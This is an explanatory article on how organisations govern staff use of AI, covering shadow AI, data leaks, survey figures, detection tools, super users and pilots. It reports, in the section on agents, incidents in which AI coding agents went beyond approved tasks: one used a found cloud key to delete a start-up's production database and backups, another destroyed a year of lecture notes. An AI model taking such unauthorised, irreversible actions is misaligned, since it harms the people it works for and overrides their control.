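# AI governance inside organisations: from employee experiments to written rules

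## What does an organisation have to govern when its staff use AI?

AI governance inside an organisation is how a firm, public body or charity decides which artificial intelligence systems its people may use, for what work and with what information, and who answers for the result. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) defines it for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request, as a "structured framework of policies and practices", and includes systems an organisation buys as well as those it builds. After OpenAI released its chat assistant ChatGPT in late 2022, office workers took up such tools quickly and often on their own initiative, and written rules have mostly come afterwards.

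Most organisations use AI but don't build it. A builder collects training data, trains and tests a model, and is responsible for how it behaves in general. An organisation that uses the finished system decides who gets access, what they may type into it and what happens to the output. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the builder a provider and an organisation that uses a system under its own authority a deployer. VNG (2025), the association of Dutch municipalities, expects councils to be mainly deployers. By its analysis, however, a council can become a provider by developing a system itself, or by using a general tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot in one of the Act's high-risk areas, for instance access to essential services. A benefits clerk who starts assessing claimants' eligibility with a chat assistant could therefore make the council a provider.

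### Assistants, built-in features and agents

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the form of workplace AI that most people know. An employee types a question or pastes in a document, and the assistant returns text. These are general-purpose AI tools, meaning that people can use them for many tasks the buyer never listed.

The obvious risk is that confidential text leaves the organisation. In the autumn of 2025, staff at the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI websites, including ChatGPT. Illingworth recounts the case from Dutch news reports in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* The uploads came mainly from the council's care and support departments and included CVs, internal reports and paperwork under the Dutch Youth Act. The council found them through a sample check of its outgoing data traffic, reported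 them to the data protection authority on 23 October 2025, and barred its staff from public AI websites the same day. It could not establish how much data staff had uploaded. The broadcaster NOS later put the uploads at over 1,000 documents within one month. It also reported that OpenAI had not confirmed deleting the files, although the council had requested this. In *AI in the Workplace*, the lawyer Westhoeve (2026) attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience rather than malice.

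What happens to text that staff paste into a chat assistant depends a good deal on the type of account, even when the product looks the same. According to Illingworth's comparison of the companies' published terms, OpenAI may train its models on what people type into a personal ChatGPT account unless they switch that setting off, but by default it does not train on content from the business versions.

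AI also arrives inside software that the organisation already uses. Microsoft offers Copilot within its customers' own Microsoft accounts, and Google has put Gemini into Workspace, its office suite. Suppliers can add such features to products that the organisation approved years ago for other reasons, so it may never explicitly decide to adopt AI. People worry less about leaks here, with some reason, because the supplier has a contract with the employer. Microsoft says it does not train its foundation models on Copilot prompts and responses. It does store both, and the customer's administrators can search them.

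A contract does not make AI output accurate, however. When Illingworth asked for an AI summary of a research paper Illingworth had written, the summary included a finding that was not in the paper. The same kind of error could happen at an insurer whose email program has a "summarise" button. A claims handler might summarise a customer's policy, get a summary that mentions flood cover the policy excludes, and copy that sentence into a reply. The customer would then have a false statement from the insurer, even though no confidential text had leaked and the handler had used only approved software. Whether the handler did anything wrong would depend on whether the insurer had asked staff to check summaries against the original.

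An agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, such as sending messages or changing files, with little step-by-step direction. It can cause damage by taking an action that nobody approved. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes how this happened at a start-up called PocketOS in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus, was doing a routine task when it found a key to the company's Amazon cloud account in the code it was scanning. It used the key to reach the live production database and deleted it along with the backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, adds that the agent then produced an apology. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar accident outside the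 software industry, in which a Claude agent assigned to renumber pages also destroyed a year of lecture notes.

In both cases a person had approved a task, and the agent's actions went well beyond it. Advice such as "read the output before you use it" works tolerably for chat assistants but does little for agents, because it depends on a person having time to check the output before it takes effect. At PocketOS the deletion took nine seconds. For agents, it is more useful to govern which files, accounts and keys the software can reach.

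### One norm, followed from principle to instruction

Organisations try to prevent such accidents with layers of documents. At the top is a principle, which expresses an aim. The AI framework consists of the roles, decision rights, review process and documents an organisation uses to make decisions about AI. (The word also appears in the titles of published standards, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency, which an organisation may borrow from or ignore.) The framework includes the AI policy, a binding document that sets out what staff may, must and must not do. A guideline is non-binding advice, with examples, that helps staff apply the policy.

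Eindhoven had "protect client data" as a principle. The council's privacy principles, published in the municipal gazette, Gemeenteblad (2025), commit it to always handling personal data respectfully and carefully. In a privacy document of 26 September 2025, four weeks before the council reported the leak, Gemeente Eindhoven (2025) defined personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person, which clearly includes a youth-care file, and counted temporary workers and interns as staff. But the principle doesn't specify what careful handling involves, so a social worker with a long file and a deadline could sincerely believe that summarising it in a chat window was careful enough.

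The framework assigns the jobs needed to apply the norm. Somebody has to keep the list of permitted tools, somebody needs the power to grant exceptions, and somebody has to sort the organisation's information into data classes by sensitivity, such as public, internal, confidential or restricted. The policy can then set which classes may go into which tools. It might read: "Staff may put public and internal information into the organisation's own assistant. Staff must not put confidential or restricted information into any AI tool without written permission from the privacy officer." A guideline then helps people recognise a confidential document, ideally with awkward examples, such as a letter with the name removed that still describes a family the whole village would know.

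The clerk at the front desk needs even plainer instructions, which say to open the assistant from the intranet page with the work account, check the file's label, and write the summary by hand if the label is "confidential" or "restricted". These instructions take almost no interpretation to follow, and the organisation can write them only after people higher up have settled the tools, the classes and the exceptions.

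Permitting a tool and permitting a class of data to be put into it are separate decisions, and an organisation can easily make one and forget the other. In 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the American government's networks, obtained special permission to use ChatGPT while the parent department blocked it for other employees. According to a Politico report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Gottumukkala then uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive material not meant for the public. None of the files was classified. The report prompted a letter to the agency from Senator Grassley (2026).

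The dates remain in dispute. Officials told Politico that security sensors flagged the uploads in August, but CISA says Gottumukkala last used the tool in mid-July, under an authorised temporary exception. International Business Times UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treats the agency's statement as disproving the officials' timeline, but the statement is only one side's account. On either account, permission to use ChatGPT did not settle which markings a document could carry and still be uploaded.

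*Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* (Hartholt, 2026) reported in October that when Dutch officials prepare policy with ChatGPT or Copilot, their chats can become public under the country's open government law, and deleting a chat can have legal consequences. Existing law largely covers the situation, but public bodies did not yet have practical guidelines, so an official willing to obey the law might still not know whether to delete a chat.

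### Why AI is awkward to write rules for

Rules for ordinary office software can be short. A payroll program, for example, calculates pay, its supplier documents how, and the employer mainly has to decide who may log in. General-purpose AI tools differ on all three points.

To begin with, one tool serves an unlimited number of tasks. Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, who synthesised 28 earlier reviews and research agendas, contrast generative AI with previous waves of the technology, which people mostly confined to narrow and specific applications. The Dutch council of Meierijstad gives an idea of the spread. In the introduction to its AI policy, Gemeente Meierijstad (2025) looks forward both to handling permit applications more efficiently and to predicting when public spaces will need maintenance, and these are only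 the uses the council thought to mention. Staff with a chat assistant will find others by the end of the week. A list of permitted tasks therefore goes out of date almost at once, and this is one reason why the imagined policy above refers to data classes and barely mentions tasks. (There are deeper reasons why no list of rules can be complete, and they apply to rules of every kind.)

The output also varies from run to run, because these systems are probabilistic. An employer can test a payroll program on known cases and then more or less trust it. Testing an AI assistant on fifty letters shows roughly how often it gets letters wrong, but doesn't guarantee that the next one will be right. Approving a tool therefore gives much less assurance than it used to, and somebody still has to be responsible for each piece of text that leaves the office.

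Organisations also have to govern AI tools they never bought. Employers have long controlled software when they buy and install it, because the IT department, the lawyers and the budget holder can review it then. A chat assistant needs only a browser and perhaps an email address, so staff can start using one without that review. The result is shadow AI, the use of AI for work outside the systems and processes the organisation has approved. Joshi and colleagues use the term for unauthorised models that escape organisational oversight, and the general press has since adopted it. *Why staff using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work could create problems* (Abigael, 2026) relays experts' warnings that shadow AI can expose firms to data breaches. An employee who uses a personal ChatGPT account for work at a firm that pays for the business version is also using shadow AI, because the definition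 depends on approval, not on the brand of the tool.

Prohibiting AI use does not eliminate it. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority described several breaches in which employees had shared personal data with chatbots, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. In one, an employee of a medical practice had entered patients' medical data against the employer's instructions. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reports that the authority has warned that reports of such breaches are increasing and has urged organisations to adopt policies on AI tools. That is reasonable advice, though the medical practice's instructions did not prevent its breach.

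Easy access also lets ordinary employees become good at using AI. A super user, or champion, is an employee, usually outside IT, who becomes skilled with a tool early and helps colleagues use it. Super users often know more about what the assistant does to a real case file than anyone on the committee that will eventually regulate it. Some learned through a pilot, a limited trial with a start and an end, followed by a decision. Others learned through what their employer would now call shadow AI, so asking them how they learned can be awkward.

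That leaves any employer with three questions. The first is how written rules come about when the employees whose experience should inform them started using AI without permission. The second is why the rules stay incomplete and arrive late, even where capable people write them. Jarzębowicz and colleagues see a persistent mismatch between a technical side that evolves fast and a social side that adapts slowly, but such a mismatch could have several causes, and an employer can address only some of them. The third is what the rules should contain so that the social worker with the long file, the claims handler with the "summarise" button and the engineer about to start an agent can each find out, before acting, what the organisation expects of them.

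## Why does AI use start with employees, and how much of it is hidden?

In August 2026, 53% of employees in the United States used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Only 26% said their employer had communicated a clear plan for bringing AI into its existing practices. These figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup surveys a random sample from a panel that it also recruits at random, and weights the answers to match national demographics, so its count of who uses AI at work is better than most. However, the published figures don't separate approved tools from unapproved ones.

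In Gallup's poll, 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI. Gallup's page describes this as 49% of organisations, but the two shares can differ because a few very large employers can account for many employees.

### Why employees get there first

An employee can try a chat assistant for almost nothing. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who use AI, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, and 18% used public tools that they had to pay for. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

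The benefit also goes to the employee first. Workplace users of AI assistants in Britain estimate, generously, that they save an average of 7.75 hours a week, according to Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. Asked what they would do with the time, they most often said they would improve their work/life balance (37%). The employer bears most of the risk. If a case file leaks, the organisation has to report the breach, yet only 32% of Microsoft's respondents said they were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data that people put into consumer AI tools.

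Employers are slow to offer an approved alternative. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, points out that government agencies often need a long time to buy and approve software, while free tools are available at once. IT departments have long complained of shadow IT, meaning hardware and software that staff adopt without the department's approval. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, trace it to business units that need tools faster than central IT can supply them. In Microsoft's survey, 28% of respondents said their company had no approved option, while 41% said they were used to consumer tools in private life, which suggests that buying a licence solves only part of the problem.

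Many employees also don't know the rules. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 56% of AI users had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 19% of employees didn't know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 78% of executives want to discipline staff for shadow AI, but only 21% of workers recall a warning about AI policy and 34% don't know which tools their employer has approved. Yet 62% of the same executives said people overstate the risk of shadow AI compared with the risk of not using AI, so the message to staff is unclear. Even where guidance exists, it is often too general to apply to a particular task. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees in which 21% said they had clear guidelines for their own role.

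Jonathan, Kuika Watat and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Governance-Practice Gap*, conducted sixteen interviews with staff at different levels of one public organisation in Kenya. Employees began using generative AI on their own, and shadow AI became widespread while formal controls lagged behind. In the meantime, managers gave informal guidance and strengthened human oversight, and people remained accountable for the work. Sixteen interviews in one organisation can't establish how common this pattern is.

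Australian researchers found much the same in a setting where one would expect tighter control. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 operators of communications, energy and water networks between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants at 26 of the 27 described shadow AI as common. It had started before the operators provided sanctioned tools and continued afterwards. Its users included administrators with elevated permissions, and one interviewee admitted to preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool. The remaining operator said it had observed no shadow AI, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

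### Why people keep quiet about it

Confusion about the rules would be enough to make some people cautious, since asking whether a tool is allowed reveals an interest in it. But employees also hide AI use that nobody has forbidden. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, IT, management and the creative industries who used generative AI at least weekly. They excluded anyone whose organisation explicitly prohibited it, so fear of breaking a ban can't explain why interviewees hid their use.

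Earlier research had attributed concealment to shame or a wish for status, but Xia and colleagues found something closer to professional pride. Their interviewees also saw the ability to remove the telltale signs of AI from a text as evidence that they knew their field, because it takes expertise to notice what sounds wrong and fix it. But the same people had learned a lot from colleagues who shared what they knew, and a text with every trace of AI removed teaches colleagues nothing about using it. If the pattern holds beyond these 19 interviews, the most skilful users will be among the hardest to find, which is a problem for any employer about to write rules.

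Employees may also hide AI use out of shame. Atlassian, which sells software for teams, ran an experiment in which nearly 1,000 American knowledge workers (people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information) judged a hypothetical colleague. When the colleague disclosed having used AI, participants rated that person as much lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project, even when the output was identical. A hypothetical colleague has no track record, so the penalty may well be smaller for someone whose work the team has known for years, but it is still rational to worry about it. According to the Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use*, people may keep their AI use secret because they think of it as cheating or fear looking lazy or less capable.

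Employees also feel pressure to use the tools. In the Melbourne study, 48% of AI users worried about being left behind if they didn't. Someone who believes that everybody must use AI but that admitting to it looks bad will tend to use it without telling anyone.

Employees who don't mention their AI use aren't always hiding it. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports a survey by the software company Slingshot in which 45% of employees said they keep their AI use quiet. Workers under 29 mostly said they feared being judged or seeming to cut corners, while older workers more often said they saw no need to mention it.

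Unapproved use isn't always secret. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed American adults by the news site Cybernews, reported by MarketingProfs, 59% used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved, and 57% said their direct manager knew about such use and supported it. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use unapproved tools. Employees also sometimes hide approved use, for example by passing off the output of the firm's licensed assistant as unaided work. Checking which tools people open wouldn't reveal this.

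### Samsung's ban and the NCSC's warning

In the best-known early leak, Samsung discovered in 2023 that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and it banned generative AI tools for its staff. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, which uses the case to warn local organisations, says that the employees were engineers, the code was proprietary and the exposure was unintentional. Two years later, Eindhoven's council also imposed a ban after discovering a leak, and neither ban could undo the earlier uploads.

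Official advice in Britain now assumes that such use will continue. On 7 September 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about shadow AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency expects the practice to persist because employees take up new services faster than organisations can assess them and offer alternatives. It recommends reducing shadow AI rather than trying to eliminate it. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" and should talk openly with staff about the tools they want.

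CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'* reports the agency's view that employees turn to unauthorised tools when the approved ones don't meet their needs, or when policies are unclear or too strict. The NCSC's older guidance on shadow IT similarly says that malice is rarely the cause and that staff are usually struggling to do a task with the sanctioned tools. ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* uses the word "crackdown" in its headline, but the guidance it quotes asks employers to understand what their staff need, so that they can offer secure ways of meeting it.

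The warning still describes serious risks. These include leaks through consumer chat assistants and the possibility that an attacker who exploits a weakness in an agent could gain whatever data, services and privileges the agent has.

The NCSC illustrated the scale of the problem with a figure from a Microsoft survey. Microsoft commissioned Censuswide to survey 2,003 UK employees in October 2025, and 71% said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work at some point. The share who did so every week, 51%, is a better guide to habitual use. Microsoft sells the approved alternative, and its announcement quotes the head of its UK business saying that only "enterprise-grade" AI will do. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but it comes from one vendor's survey, and the NCSC added no evidence of its own.

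### What the surveys measure

The Melbourne study is the largest independent source on rule-breaking. KPMG helped to fund it, but the university team conducted the research independently. The researchers put the employee questions to 32,352 people between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, through online panels matched to each country's population by age, gender and region. Of those who use AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their organisation's policies or guidelines, and 61% said they had avoided revealing their use. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so these answers are now about two years old.

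Both headline figures include people who answered "rarely". Without them, 31% had broken the rules and 42% had avoided revealing their use. Both figures also leave out the 27% of employees who never use AI at work. Among all employees, about 32% had broken a rule about AI at least once, and about 23% had done so more than rarely. Those shares are still large, but the headline "44% of employees" overstates how many people broke the rules.

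The 44% figure for rule-breaking is puzzling because only 47% of employees said their organisation had either guidance on generative AI or a ban on it. Unless nearly everyone with such a rule had broken it, some respondents must have guessed or had other rules in mind, perhaps a general duty of confidentiality.

More recent surveys are smaller, and most of them come from companies with something to sell. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* describes one by PagerDuty, which makes software for IT teams, and the Isle of Man centre cites another by the technology company WalkMe. The questions differ at least as much as the answers:

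| Reported by | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, from Thomson Reuters, 2026 | Professionals across industries | Tools the organisation has not sanctioned | 34% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Use that contravened policies or guidelines | 44% |
| MarketingProfs, from Cybernews, 2025 | Employed US adults | Tools the employer hasn't approved | 59% |
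| TechRadar, from PagerDuty, 2026 | Office professionals | Tools they thought they were not permitted to use | 66% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | UK employees | Unapproved consumer tools, ever | 71% |
| HRD, from a Pollfish survey, 2026 | Employees | Tools they had found for themselves | 76% |
| Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, from WalkMe, 2025 | Employees | Unapproved tools | 78% |

An employer may have no objection to a tool that an employee found alone, particularly if the employer supplies no AI tools and has no policy. Every AI tool is unapproved at such an employer, but employees who use one aren't disobeying anyone. PagerDuty's question is the strictest of these because it covers tools that people believed were off limits, yet the figure was still 66%. This suggests that some of the figures are high for reasons other than the wording.

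The surveys most likely disagree because different people answer them. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work in August 2026, with or without permission. A year earlier, Cybernews had found that 59% of employed Americans used unapproved AI tools. Both figures can't be true of the same workforce, since everyone who uses unapproved AI tools is also an AI user. The Melbourne team's online panels also gave higher figures than Gallup, with 58% to 66% of employees in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia using AI at work in late 2024. People who answer online surveys are probably keener on AI than those who don't. If Gallup's figure is right, at most about half of American employees use shadow AI, and presumably a good deal fewer, because some of the use Gallup counts is approved.

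Gillespie and colleagues warn that self-reporting may instead make their figures too low, even though the survey was anonymous, because people prefer to give answers that make them look good. Somebody who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it from a researcher. It is hard to say whether this bias is larger than the one from recruiting online volunteers, so the figures could be too high or too low.

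Surveys of leaders don't solve this problem. One of the Australian interviewees estimated that 80% or 90% of people used shadow AI, but that was an impression, not a count. Fortune (2025) reported that a 2025 MIT study found employees at over 90% of companies regularly using personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The study drew on a review of some 300 public AI projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. Because the 90% figure counts companies, a firm with three such employees counts as much as a firm with three thousand, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people are involved.

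People who repeat statistics like these can also lose track of which group a percentage describes. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 2024 and found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work, and that 78% of those users brought their own tools. Canale and Soulis quote both numbers correctly, but Xia and colleagues describe the second as 78% of the 31,000 surveyed. The share of knowledge workers who brought their own tools is closer to 59% (78% of 75%).

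The standard figures on what shadow AI costs have also been quoted without their base. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found that one in five of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach involving shadow AI. Every organisation in the study had already been breached, so the figure isn't the chance that an ordinary organisation will have such a breach. Canale and Soulis state the base in their introduction but omit it a page or so later.

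IBM also found that breaches cost about $670,000 more on average at organisations where shadow AI was widespread. This is a correlation, so the unapproved tools may not have caused the difference. An organisation with a lot of shadow AI may also have a poor inventory of its systems, a small security team, or data scattered over many services, and any of these could make a breach more expensive even if nobody used AI. Isolating the effect of shadow AI would require comparing organisations that are otherwise alike. Without that comparison, the figure is a reason to investigate shadow AI but a weak basis for setting a budget.

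### What detection software can add

An employer can detect some AI use without relying on what people admit. When shadow AI meant pasting text into a website, the organisation's network could log the visit. Agents are harder to find because they run on the employee's own machine, which security teams call an endpoint, and reach an AI model by many routes. Network monitoring shows an encrypted connection, often through infrastructure that unrelated services share. If the model runs on the laptop, there may be no outside connection to detect.

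Telemetry from developers' machines gives some idea of what surveys miss. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's data from nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an agent access to other tools or data. The vendor found such servers on machines outside the company's central inventory. The Australian interviewees, by contrast, reported no use of agents. Operators of water and power networks may have been more careful than software developers, or the senior staff interviewed may not have noticed any agent use.

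Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers to find out how much such software can detect. They started from the premise that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an AI agent, because many ordinary developer tools also keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands. They therefore tested each detection method against "behavioural twins", programs that act exactly like an agent but connect to a service unrelated to AI. Two detection rules based purely on behaviour flagged every twin. The new detector also checks which service a program connects to, what is in its configuration files and what the computer has run before. It flagged no twins, and it caught every test agent in most runs.

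The test was small, with 12 artificial agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, each run five times on one workstation. The people who ran it had also designed the detector. They report that for some providers the detector can identify the connection for only one to five minutes, because it depends on the computer's temporary record of addresses it has looked up. An agent that ran on and off showed up in about one scan in three. Hourly scans may still be enough for an agent that runs all day, since eight independent scans would all miss it only about 4% of the time. But an agent that does a single job in a few minutes will usually go undetected. The detector also misses agents that connect through an undeclared relay, and agents that run in a provider's cloud leave no trace on the laptop.

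A company's detector can't see an employee's own phone, and TechRadar reports that some employees use personal devices to conceal their AI use. More monitoring could push others to do the same. Canale and Soulis designed their detector with some of this in mind, so it never reads the content of people's work or blocks anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice that they have to acknowledge.

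That restraint also limits what the employer learns. When Eindhoven's council checked its outgoing traffic, it found that staff were sending personal data to AI websites, but it couldn't establish how much. A detector like this one might show a security team that an agent is running on a claims handler's laptop. Somebody would still have to ask the claims handler whether the agent was tidying a spreadsheet or working through customers' medical reports, and what had been wrong with the approved tool.

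## What do pilots and super users achieve, and where do they fall short?

A claims handler who uses an unapproved tool will probably talk about it more freely to a helpful colleague than to the security team. Organisations relied on such colleagues, known as super users, long before generative AI. They first did so when rolling out enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which handle a firm's orders, stock and accounts together, and later with electronic health records in hospitals. ERP Focus' *ERP superusers* describes the role as a bridge between a system's users and the IT staff who run it, and credits a 2006 paper by the research firm Gartner with setting out the first principles.

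### What earlier roll-outs found

The main argument for super users is that they know the work. When a large American teaching hospital introduced electronic records in 2013, staff complained that the supplier's trainers knew the software but not the ward. *A mixed methods study of how clinician ‘super users’ influence others* (Yuan, Bradley and Nembhard, 2015) compared two of the hospital's units. Managers on the geriatrics unit asked for volunteers to be super users, while managers on the cardiology unit picked people they thought were good with technology. The researchers spent 115 hours observing, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 43 clinicians before and after the launch.

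The volunteer super users went round offering help, explained why a step was necessary and passed tips to everyone. The appointed ones mostly waited for questions and tended to help their friends. A few months after the launch, clinicians on the volunteers' unit rated the system easier to use than those on the appointees' unit did (3.25 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for pre-launch ratings. The appointees' unit, cardiology, had more super users for its size (nine for 48 staff, against six for 42), so having more of them was evidently not enough.

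The study is small, though, and volunteering may not have caused the difference. The geriatrics managers also backed the change more actively, while the cardiology managers left the first night shift short of support. The study measured the clinicians' own opinions of how easy the system was, and the volunteers had been telling them it was great.

Both units also had problems with their super users. Some were exhausted and lost patience with colleagues, or forgot what they had taught to whom. Some younger super users invented workarounds that other staff copied, and the unit ended up using the system incorrectly.

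Employers have often neglected the super user role. *The Relevance of KES-Oriented Processes for the Implementation of ERP Systems* (2023), a study of four German companies, found that they chose their "key users" (super users) haphazardly and prepared them badly. Most other employees then had to learn by trial and error. The wind turbine maker Vestas had a systematic process for choosing and training super users, which Obwegeser, Danielsen and colleagues turned into a template for other firms. In one hospital roll-out described in *Understanding key factors affecting electronic medical record implementation*, super users volunteered and got no extra pay, although the project team tested them and certified them for a particular ward.

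*The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services* (Pettersen, Eide and Berg, 2024) covers 23 studies, which use 20 different names for the role. Only one study mentioned extra pay for champions, and only one other mentioned time set aside for the job. Many of the studies describe champions as important for success, but only three made the role their main subject. Much of the praise therefore comes from people who mentioned a helpful colleague when asked about a whole roll-out.

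### What super users do with AI

The older research applies only partly to AI. Super users of an ERP system or a health record teach a correct procedure, but a chat assistant doesn't come with one. Somebody has to discover, for example, that it drafts a decent letter to a landlord but makes mistakes in a benefits calculation. Improvisation that would count as a workaround in a hospital record may therefore produce the discovery the organisation needs.

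A super user's role starts with finding uses for AI. *The AI Adoption Puzzle* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2025), written for the consultancy BCG, distinguishes champions, who test tools openly and share the results, from independent explorers, who often experiment in their own time or with unapproved tools. Explorers can often identify practical uses before the formal strategy includes them.

Super users also teach their colleagues. In BCG's surveys of software developers, 69% put learning from peers among their top three ways to build AI skills. The office workers Xia and colleagues interviewed learned mostly through casual conversation, and some teams regularly discussed how people were using AI at their weekly meetings. Colleagues also helped them judge output when a task was new or outside their expertise.

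Collecting failures is just as useful, and much easier to neglect. If the insurer's "summarise" button adds flood cover to the summary of a policy that excludes it, the handler who notices will correct the letter and move on. A super user can write the case down, check whether colleagues have seen the same thing and warn them. Atlassian says its own super users do something similar, showing colleagues their mistakes as well as the finished product. In a survey of 20,000 AI users for Microsoft's *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026), 61% of the most advanced users said their teams shared tips and mistakes, compared with 36% of the rest.

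Finally, super users pass on questions they have no power to answer. OpenAI's *The AI Champion role* (2025) asks champions to route governance questions, access problems and obstacles to "the right owners". This assumes that the owners exist. In an organisation without an AI framework, a super user who asks whether personal data may go into a tool may find that nobody is responsible for answering.

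### Citi, BBVA and Atlassian

Citi runs one of the largest documented super-user networks. In June 2025 the bank's message to staff, *Strengthening Our Commitment to AI Innovation* (2025), listed more than 2,000 AI Champions and AI Accelerators, who support colleagues and pass comments to the teams that build its tools. Citi (2025) describes the accelerators in Hungary as volunteer ambassadors who support colleagues across 18 countries. AI News' *The quiet work behind Citi's 4,000-person internal AI rollout*, relaying Business Insider, later reported a network of roughly 4,000, about one for every 45 employees, and said more than 70% of staff used approved tools. By spring 2026, according to CIO Dive (2026), the bank said more than 80% of the 180,000 employees with access used the tools regularly.

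It is unclear how much of that rise the volunteers produced. Citi was adding features to its tools at the same time, and *Citi begins retraining 175,000 employees in working with AI* (Paoli, 2025) reported that the company also started a central training programme in prompting. The published figures don't compare teams that had a champion with teams that didn't.

The Spanish bank BBVA gave staff ChatGPT Enterprise and let them build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up with instructions and documents for a particular task. OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025) reports that 83% of users were active every week and saved three hours each per week. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported about 100,000 users, with over 70% active each month. Anyone who is active weekly is also active monthly, so the active share seems to have fallen, presumably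 because the later figure includes people who were less interested. OpenAI sells the product, so it is not a neutral source, but it has little reason to publish a falling percentage.

After a six-month push to increase its share of AI super users, Atlassian concluded that its definition was misleading. In the second half of 2025, the company defined a super user as anyone who used AI tools more than about 40 times a week, and set out to double their share. The share rose from about 14% in July to 34% in December. But a salesperson who pasted in 50 prompts qualified, while a lawyer who used an agent twice a week to redesign contract reviews did not.

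The company now compares people with others in the same function and counts roughly the top tenth by weekly interactions as super users. This is fairer to lawyers as a group, but the lawyer with two very good uses a week could still miss the cutoff. The number of interactions also doesn't measure how much someone helps others, which is part of what super users do in the older sense of the term. The company then studied demonstration videos that its super users recorded, and found that they share their methods and check first drafts. It would need similar videos from ordinary users to show that these habits set super users apart.

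### A randomised trial at a European bank

Programmes like these need a comparison group, and a large trial has been designed to include one. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a registered trial at one of the largest banks in Europe, with co-investigators from several universities, BBVA and OpenAI. The plan was to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to four equal groups, which would receive short specialised training, emails that encourage AI use and share examples, both, or neither (the control group). The intervention was due to run from 18 May to 14 June 2026, and the trial to end on 31 October. The investigators have not posted results on the registry.

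In this two-by-two design, comparing the 5,000 people who get training with the 5,000 who don't gives the average effect of training, and the same comparison works for the emails. The four groups also show whether the two measures reinforce each other. Suppose training alone added four messages a week, emails alone added two, and both together added nine. The extra three would be the interaction, and a bank would then have reason to run both.

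The main outcome of the bank's trial, however, is the number of messages an employee sends to OpenAI's tools. *When Less Is More* (2026) shows the weakness of such counts. When a firm required employees to make 200 queries to its AI assistant, the number of first-time users rose sharply, but so did gaming, meaning queries made to reach the target. The bank's trial sets no quota, which makes gaming less likely, and also tracks how many tools people use and whether they continue in weeks five to eight. Its listed outcomes don't include errors in the work or breaches of data rules, so a positive result would show that training gets people to use AI more, but not whether they use it well.

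The trial also can't measure what super users contribute. It randomises individuals, so a trained employee may sit next to somebody in the control group. If the trained employee passes on what the course taught, the control group improves too, and the measured effect of training shrinks. Testing the effect of super users would require randomising which teams or branches have one.

### What a pilot can and cannot show

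A pilot is a good way to find out whether a tool works in a particular setting, what staff try to do with it and which questions they ask. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes an eight-week pilot of generative AI in ordinary office programs at the North Carolina transport department, which has about 11,000 employees. Participants had to complete a one-to-two-hour course on prompting, data privacy and acceptable use before they got access. They then had live training, office hours and a weekly email of common questions, and a person had to review every AI output before use. A pilot like this gives the department a list of real staff questions to answer in its rules, which is probably more useful than the satisfaction scores.

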